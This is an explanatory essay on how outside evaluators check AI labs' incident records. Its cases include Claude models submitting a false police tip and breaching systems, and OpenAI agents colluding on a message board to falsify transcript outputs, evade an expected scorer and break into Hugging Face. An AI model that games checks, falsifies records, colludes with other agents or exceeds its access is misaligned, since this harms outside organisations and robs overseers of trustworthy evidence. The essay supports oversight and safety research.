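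### A false tip to the police

Labs keep far more transcripts than any public leaderboard does. In 2026, Anthropic searched its transcripts for cases where Claude models had done something unintended on real systems, and the results depended heavily on where it looked.

Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which the company disclosed on 30 July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering files to share with METR, and found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In all four cases, the instructions said that Claude was in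 a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan picked out. On 9 September, the company reported finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

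On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, which the company considers much less severe. Some Claude models had exploited software flaws to run commands on other people's servers. Others had got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool.

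Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. One of the forms the model submitted was on a website where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July, on a page about one of the killings, it wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named there, although the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields blank.

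Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October, according to press reports, or 8 October, according to its own account. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The delay would have mattered even more if Anthropic had deleted the transcript. A 30-day deletion rule would have erased it on 17 August, six weeks before anyone knew to look for it, and a 60-day rule would also have been too short. A 90-day rule would have saved the Philadelphia transcript but not the one from January, which was at least six months old when Anthropic found it. A lab that deletes transcripts on a short schedule could truthfully report that a search of its records had found no incidents.

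The case is also unusual because a second record existed outside the lab. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the website's records. The system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police could therefore confirm, without relying on Anthropic, that the tip existed, when it arrived and that no detective had wasted time on it.

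The police could not confirm Anthropic's explanation in the same way. The company believes that Claude was only producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view. This is plausible given the task, but the evidence for it is in Claude's instructions and any reasoning it wrote down, and a tip form records neither. The police also could not know how many forms Claude had submitted elsewhere.

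Outsiders could check much less about most of the other cases. Anthropic gave fewer details about them and did not name the organisations involved, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency concerned. An agency that knows the date of an incident can check its own server logs, if it still has them, but a journalist or researcher doesn't know which organisation to ask. Some details came out gradually. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported in December that Claude had filed 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, and that none had been processed when the filings came to light.

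Conrad Stosz of Transluce welcomed Anthropic's decision to disclose the October cases but said the cases showed the need for independent verification. Transluce does such verification, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, everything known about the number and severity of the incidents comes from searches that Anthropic designed, ran on its own files and reported, and its first search missed a case.

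As part of its September assessment, Anthropic published a full transcript from one of the cybersecurity incidents, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The company had edited the transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, then tested how the model would continue. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. With the original transcript, other researchers can judge whether the edits were a fair test and, if they have access to the same model, try different ones.

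## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI had to work out what its own agents had done to another company, and it let three outside researchers read many of the transcripts: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the attack and, in unusual detail, the limits of the evidence they had.

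On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but agents stuck on impossible tasks found that they could leave each other messages on Artifactory, the server from which they installed software packages. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never set up a check of the transcripts. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly in the hope of learning how the supposed scorer worked. By 13 July, they had run code on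 41 of Hugging Face's production data-processing workers and downloaded four of its private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack first, on 16 July. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI realised that the attackers were its own agents. By then it held the transcripts, the message board and both models involved (GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model). Hugging Face held the records of what had reached its own servers.

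### The dates and the questions

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms on 29 July. OpenAI set the period under investigation, which ran from 26 June, when it said an agent first gained administrator rights on Artifactory, to 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. But almost all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later.

These dates leave out earlier and later activity by agents. Agents had been leaving each other notes on Artifactory during training since May, and after 13 July they compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. No outsider has published an investigation of the later episode, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel finds more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face.

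It is also unclear whether the messages on an earlier message board still exist. Heavy traffic from the agents crashed Artifactory on 4 July, and two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server. OpenAI told the investigators that the switch had erased all the earlier messages, but it wrote in its technical report that it preserved the old server's storage. Both could be true if the messages disappeared from the working server but survived in the stored copy, where somebody could still read them. At the investigators' request, OpenAI provided the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained administrator rights, which shows the agent coming across a message board where other agents were trying to help one another. The investigators saw no other transcript from before the switch and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

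The agreement listed seven questions. Six were similar to ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour.

ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour, because an agent with an impossible task has little to do except look for ways to cheat. But the agreement barred the investigators from examining how the behaviour arose in training, so ExploitGym was the only possible cause they had an explicit mandate to assess. One OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed each other's requests so readily, but the investigators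 could not pursue this.

The investigation's scope also excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident. According to the technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity on 27 June, ten days before the runs that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and says it is still reviewing its processes. Nobody outside the company has reported on what the staff knew when they gave that advice.

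### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July, expecting a single two-day visit. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts. Late on the final day they also received the full set of 1.2 million board entries, mostly file fragments.

OpenAI had selected these first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. This was a sensible way to find the attackers quickly, but it worked poorly for learning what the agents were doing the rest of the time, or why, since an agent that spent three days organising other work on the board might never have used any of the search terms.

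The investigators said so in their first draft, which drew no confident conclusions. On 3 August, they sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of transcripts. They also offered to continue with the existing set as long as they could describe its gaps clearly. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying that assembling the full data would take substantially longer.

During their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators measured the gaps in the transcripts by checking them against the message board, a separate record of the same events. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found transcripts for only three of these.

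Three out of 15 is 20%, but with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI searched the same 15 more thoroughly and found six. It then traced 25% of a larger sample of around 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. Allowing for writers the search had missed, OpenAI estimated the share at roughly 30%. Most of the activity behind the attack was therefore missing from the transcripts the outsiders had studied, and they could not have discovered this from the transcripts alone.

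OpenAI reported this result on 12 August and invited the investigators back. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler rule. The rule was to include every ExploitGym run by either model between 7 and 13 July whose transcript contained the address of the main message board. Of these, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some were already in the first set, so the total came to about 1,300 different transcripts.

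The wider set changed the findings considerably. "PHASEONE", which the investigators had seen all over the board, was the name of an agent. They had taken it for a stage in some large project. A successor with a similar name and a much larger budget had given other agents hundreds of assignments, mostly on ways to make cheating look legitimate. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. Once they had the transcripts of most of the writers and readers, they could see what a message had meant to the agent that sent it and what the recipient did next.

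The investigators also discovered only on their third visit that agents had deliberately put false information in some of the transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed it, so extra time helped as well as extra data. Still, a report based on the first two visits would have treated those transcripts as reliable.

The wider set also supports a different account of the motive, because the agents' reasoning showed that they already had the answers and were looking for clues about the scorer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions. That was a natural guess from what they did, and it reflected what OpenAI and Hugging Face had made public by late July. Looking for clues about the scorer is a more elaborate form of cheating than stealing solutions, and more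 worrying for anyone designing safeguards.

### How complete the final set was

The investigators repeated their test on the third visit, with 100 randomly chosen messages from 7 to 13 July. This time they traced 93 of the messages to the exact action that had produced them. For six more they identified the agent but not the action, and for one they found nothing.

From this they concluded that the agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is a little stronger than the sample alone supports, because with one failure in 100, the true share could plausibly be as low as about 95%. But the improvement on the second visit is far too large to be due to chance.

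Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some stopped early. In other cases the container, the isolated software environment where the agent worked, had reset to an earlier state, erasing the most recent part of the record. One agent was puzzled to find messages it had written but did not remember. The investigators believe they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

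The test also starts from messages on the main board, so it can't detect agents that communicated only by other routes. Agents passed notes through other parts of Artifactory and shared files on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on Artifactory. That figure fits what the investigators saw, but they did not examine it carefully.

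OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. But they could only request data from the company, not access its systems directly, so they could not compare the files with the originals. The tracing test offers some reassurance, because more messages would have had no traceable writer if OpenAI had held back the transcripts of many active agents. The test would not reveal a missing passage of reasoning that never led to a message, however, and OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the message board. Nothing suggests that OpenAI tampered with either one, and the company helped expose the gaps in its own first selection.

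### Transcripts that recorded false results

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so many looked for ways to falsify the command results recorded there, and some succeeded. The investigators found clear evidence of falsified results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST".

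All the cases the investigators found were small tests like this one and easy to recognise. But their search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board, and it was more likely to miss a subtle falsification than an obvious one. The investigators argue that agents would probably have gone through some intermediate stage between crude tests and tampering that left no trace, and they saw no sign of one. Their argument is reasonable, though they admit they cannot rule out having missed something.

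Even if OpenAI kept these transcripts intact, they could still be wrong about what happened on the machine, because a result could already have been false when the system saved it. Tamper-evident logs reveal only later changes to a record, so they would not catch this error. Investigators need a second record from a system that the agent did not control.

The agents' chain of thought was more reliable than the rest of the record. The investigators searched for agents trying to doctor their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The agents' reasoning often described the tampering openly, and the steps they took to prepare it usually remained visible in the transcript. In this incident, the chain of thought, which labs are more reluctant to share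 than any other part of the record, was also the best evidence of what was wrong with the rest. A future model that expects investigators to read its reasoning might reveal less in it.

Agents may have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. According to OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, agents had gained administrator rights by 19 July over the cluster of machines running Artifactory, which would probably have let them edit or delete messages. The investigators saw agents try to do this before 13 July but never saw one succeed. They also thought the agents had little reason to alter the board, so they considered major changes unlikely.

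The investigators could not test whether the agents had altered the evidence about the earlier incident, because they would have needed the transcripts from 14 to 19 July, which fell outside the dates OpenAI had set. The cut-off also excluded a later incident.

A few of the messages had some protection against tampering. On 13 July, 19 agents posted cryptographic keys on the board and used them to sign 429 messages, so that other agents could verify who had written them. A valid signature shows that a message has not changed since the holder of the key signed it. But the keys were on the same board as the messages, so an agent with administrator rights might have been able to replace both.

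### What Hugging Face could confirm

Hugging Face's records were outside OpenAI's control, so they provided a second record for checking a transcript that might be falsified. A false result on an agent's own machine would not change the request Hugging Face had received.

Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Its post-mortem, published on 29 July, included code and evidence from its systems. Forlini found it noticeably more technical than OpenAI's report, which was nearly all text. Wijk and colleagues used both companies' timelines for the technical details of the attack and focused on the agents' behaviour.

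The two sides' records are consistent about the end of the attack. Hugging Face reported that it shut the attackers out on 13 July, and the transcripts from that day show agents finding that their stolen credentials no longer worked.

Hugging Face could also help settle details that are unclear in the other accounts. OpenAI says that on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent finding two working credentials that day. The numbers may refer to different stages of the same search, and Hugging Face could check which credentials the attackers used. Agents also tried to create new Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI told the investigators that it had not observed any successful attempt, but Hugging Face's records of new accounts would be better evidence.

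Timing is another example. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within its limits on time and computing. The investigators estimated them from times the agents happened to see, for instance in a website's reply. In most of their tests the estimates were within a minute, but a few were off by hours. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions as a check. Hugging Face's server records could provide an independent check for any action that reached the company.

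Hugging Face saw only part of what the agents did. The 17,600 actions average about 25 for each of the 700 agents, while many of the transcripts ran to millions of words. Hugging Face could see the break-in but not the planning, the recruitment or the motive, and it could not identify the attacker. In its first disclosure, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it described an autonomous system carrying out thousands of actions from many short-lived environments and said that the model behind it was still unknown. Without OpenAI's records, Hugging Face might never have learned who attacked it, even if it knew exactly what had happened to its servers.

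### Reading the logs with OpenAI's model

Three people could not have read the transcripts themselves. If each transcript contained two million tokens, a conservative guess, reading one would have taken about 100 hours at an ordinary pace, and reading 1,300 would have taken one person about 65 working years.

The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, sort the messages and pick out passages for a human to read. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free use of its models, and METR took no other payment. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off the safety filters that had interfered with reading about hacking.

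GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on it, and the rest ran on the research model. The investigators saw no specific case of Sol lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Cotra thinks Sol did not deceive them but admits there is no way to confirm it. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", from "slop", slang for low-quality AI output.

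Ordinary mistakes are better documented. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, a problem that Semafor highlighted. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second one, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had obtained approval on the message board from other agents, which were in fact its accomplices.

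This bias matters for one of the investigators' main findings, that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but only rarely about hiding from humans. The finding would be fairly reassuring if true, but it comes largely from searches by a model that tended to give the agents the benefit of the doubt, and the investigators warn that stronger examples may exist.

A model from another company would have been a useful second reader. OpenAI might well have objected to sending its raw chains of thought to a competitor's servers, but running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own premises would have avoided the need to do so.

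By the end, the investigators were short of time more than data. They ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts but did not have time to absorb much of the analysis from three of them, including one for sophisticated attempts to evade monitoring. METR had acknowledged before the investigation began that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

The investigators also had to leave the transcripts behind each time they left OpenAI. In a footnote, they say they aren't certain which agent gave a particular order, because they were off the premises when they wrote that passage. In describing their methods, they mention some early searches that they can no longer recall. These are small points, but they show the difference between access and custody, because the investigators had read the evidence but could not look at it again when a question came up.

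### What OpenAI let them publish

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and general terms of their work, which is why readers know about the dates, the seven questions and the missing model. In this respect, the publication terms were looser than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI released in 2025, which made the agreement itself confidential.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, which covered nearly everything the investigators had learned. It reviewed drafts in four rounds between 2 and 24 August. The investigators tried to agree with OpenAI on wording that would at least tell readers what kind of information was missing. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

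This statement is useful because the people who made it saw both versions and would damage their reputations by getting it wrong. But readers still can't judge some of the redactions for themselves. OpenAI removed some of the context on how it had trained and used the research model, and part of a calculation of how much activity the container resets had erased. The investigators first estimated 7.5%. They believe the real figure is 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers have to take the correction on trust. The lower estimate is probably about right, because the tracing test points to a similar figure.

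OpenAI also limited the report to 30 quotations from the raw chain of thought, citing intellectual property. The private version that the investigators gave OpenAI had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased other passages in curly brackets and used a second kind of bracket for anything they weren't sure they had understood.

The limit mattered because the agents wrote in a compressed style that was often ambiguous. In one passage, an agent considered whether a new method of falsifying results could be used to fake a legitimate success, and seemed unsure. The passage was not among the 30, and the investigators thought it too unclear to paraphrase safely, so they described it in a single sentence. Another researcher could have offered a different reading if the original words had been available.

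Even so, the public got much more raw evidence from the outsiders than from OpenAI. Forlini notes that the company's own report, published the same day, omitted the prompt it had given the agents and all the messages its staff had shown at Black Hat. OpenAI did not respond to her question about the prompt. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was disappointed by OpenAI's report, which he felt left most of the important questions unanswered, and astonished by the investigators' findings.

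### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate serious incidents like this one. The table compares the access METR asked for, as The Decoder summarises it, with the access the investigators got.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
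| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7–13 July and close to complete for the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations of some depth with nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because training was out of scope |
| For deeper investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |

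OpenAI eventually came fairly close to the proposal on transcripts and interviews. The largest gap was access to the research model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is understandable, and the encryption suggests that OpenAI has kept a copy it could run again under tighter security.

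The 1,300 transcripts show what the agents did in the situation they were in, but finding out what they would have done in a different one requires running the model. For example, the investigators' search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none did so. Some of those agents appeared to think they had no way to report it. An experimenter could give the same model an obvious way to contact a human and see whether it used it. If it did, developers could reduce the risk fairly easily, but if it ignored the option, the problem would be much more fundamental.

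Outside investigators also cannot test explanations of the behaviour that depend on the training records, because only OpenAI still has access to them. For example, the technical report mentions that the research agents had trained while the improvised message board was available, so it is plausible that they had learned to look for one.

### The dispute over independence

Critics mostly praised the investigators and objected to OpenAI's terms. They argued that a review is not independent if the company being reviewed chooses the dates, approves the questions and can redact the result. OpenAI also got credit for inviting outsiders in while keeping them away from the episodes that might have embarrassed it most. Some thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly when they saw that the agents had begun cooperating before the main period under study. OpenAI had already announced that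 it would work with METR, so a public withdrawal would have been awkward for the company.

The investigators disclosed in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from sharing information about incidents. They knew that a harsh experience might lead labs to keep outsiders away next time, and this affected their "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they stand by their conclusions on the seven questions.

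It is hard to know how much this pressure affected the report, which includes many findings that were surely unwelcome to OpenAI, such as the number of agents involved and the falsified transcripts. The pressure is more likely to have affected what the investigators emphasised, or how hard they fought over a particular redaction, than whether they reported a major finding. But outsiders cannot compare the published report with earlier drafts, and an evaluator with less standing than METR might give in more easily and not disclose it.

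METR defends accepting the terms by arguing that early, voluntary access is much better than none. The investigators arrived while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, when staff remembered the details and could pull data on request. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. The newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI was not obliged to disclose this much or to let the researchers in. Unlike a crash investigator, METR could not demand files, and California did not sue OpenAI over the attack until November. If the investigators had walked away in August, the public would have had only OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's server records, neither of which revealed that transcripts had been falsified on this scale.

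The three visits also suggest that the investigators had more influence than their critics acknowledged. They could not force OpenAI to hand over anything, but they could tell readers how incomplete the evidence was. On 3 August, OpenAI chose to proceed with the selected transcripts and accept a published warning about them. Nine days later, after its own check had confirmed that most of the relevant activity was missing, it offered the larger set. OpenAI may simply have needed the time to collect it. But a report saying the investigators had seen about 30% of the evidence would have done little for OpenAI's credibility, so their right to disclose that figure gave the company a reason to share more.

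That influence did not extend to the dates. The investigators disclosed those limits just as plainly, and OpenAI left them where they were.

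## Reviewers and assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack started work after the damage was done, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outsiders read confidential evidence when there was no emergency. Anthropic began by showing METR the full versions of documents that it would publish only in part. In the autumn of 2026, both labs announced agreements with embedded assessors, who are employees of an evaluator and work on the lab's premises and systems under agreed terms.

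### Vouching for what readers cannot see

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, but it removes some passages before publication. For its 2025 pilot report, it gave METR both the full and redacted versions and asked METR to comment publicly on the difference.

The pilot dealt with sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of its successors. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also shared an internal critique of the report, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind its ruling that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a company threshold for autonomy. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions METR's assessment would depend on and asked the company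 to confirm them. It then followed up in writing and in interviews, asking, for example, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

METR assessed what Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had weighed them fairly against the public's interest in knowing, and whether any removal affected METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had removed fairly little, mostly technical details of how it trains its models and filters their data. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each removal where it occurred, which gives readers some assurance that the rest of the text is intact. METR found the removals justified on balance. The only two that affected its own assessment were an estimate of how much more computing had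 gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details about how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of both to the public version.

A redaction statement is a reviewer's public account of what a lab removed and whether the removals mattered. Readers still can't see the evidence, but a lab that wants to hide something damaging has to get it past a reviewer who has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions. The statement's reliability depends on the reviewer's competence and independence.

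METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its chain of thought and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published one listed 9 and 3. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime. Such fixes are a good reason to have a review, but they also mean the public never saw the version of the report that METR first read.

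In March 2026, METR (2026) checked the labels Anthropic had given five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, but agreed that it was commercially sensitive. The fifth was labelled "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. These are small corrections, but a lab that expects someone to check its labels has less freedom to hide embarrassing material by labelling it "public safety".

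The next review was more critical of Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, the company had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found in May that the survey was weak evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that someone reading only the published summary would have been unlikely to spot. The company had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it.

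METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the work and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but its report did not show this. This time METR published both its original review and the one it wrote after seeing Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended the original.

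The May review also shows a limit of redaction statements. Anthropic had not marked any redactions in the section, so METR had none to assess. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the text altogether. A lab that writes for publication from the start can omit an awkward result without marking a redaction that a reviewer could assess.

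Wording can also differ between the public and private versions. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

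Anthropic's public sentence was defensible because its best guess was below two, but few readers would have inferred from "not yet" how close to two it was. They know now because METR, which is outside the company, had both texts. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November, at least two months after readers first saw Anthropic's wording.

METR has also tried reviewing several labs at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The report examines the risk from misaligned AI agents that the labs use in their own work. No lab would willingly show this material to the other three, so probably only an outsider could compare it across labs.

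Each lab approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. According to the one-sentence redaction statement for all four labs, they removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the text. That sentence covers a great deal of evidence that readers cannot see.

The assessment covered the month ending on 16 March, so it could not detect the notes that OpenAI's agents began leaving each other in May. METR's readers had no comparable report on the following months.

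### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

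METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times was also quite possible. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low in its own version, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

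Readers can therefore see how much the answer depends on the method, but much less of what METR used to interpret it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. METR could share those conclusions freely. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

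Readers depend far more on the redaction statement here than they did in the 2025 review, where METR could tell them that little had been lost. This time METR said that the redactions removed most of the important evidence, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations, which left both METR's and Anthropic's researchers very uncertain. One trustworthy reader may be enough for a clear document, but other experts might well interpret an ambiguous one differently, and they would need to see it to do so.

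Anthropic's reason for the removals is that the information could help other developers speed up. That is a commercial concern, but also a safety concern for anyone who thinks, as Anthropic says it does, that the industry is moving too fast. It is a better argument against publishing the evidence than against showing it to a few more people in confidence.

A committee of British MPs is now testing that distinction. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly accepts METR's conclusions and concedes that the redactions make its work hard for others to verify, but calls this a trade-off that the company is still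 assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title. He acknowledged the case for not publishing commercial secrets but said that it did not rule out sharing them privately with a committee doing its job, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Anthropic has some grounds for caution, since every extra copy could leak and MPs would need expert help to understand raw data on AI research. But Byrne's committee is asking for METR's finished report, which METR wrote for people outside Anthropic.

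### What the autumn agreements allow

While METR was at work, the labs made public promises about access. In September, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators at OpenAI. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That is a much weaker commitment than Altman's, because a lab could have an outside partner and still show it very little.

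Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the main terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these assessments, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design.

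Incidents are a good subject for such a team because, while gathering files for METR, Anthropic found a case that its own search had missed.

The announced terms are noticeably stricter on Anthropic than those of the assessment METR published three weeks later, for which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had begun that work two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. The narrow categories may not make much difference in practice, since "information about the design of its models" could cover a lot, but future reports will show whether they do.

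Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they evaluate.

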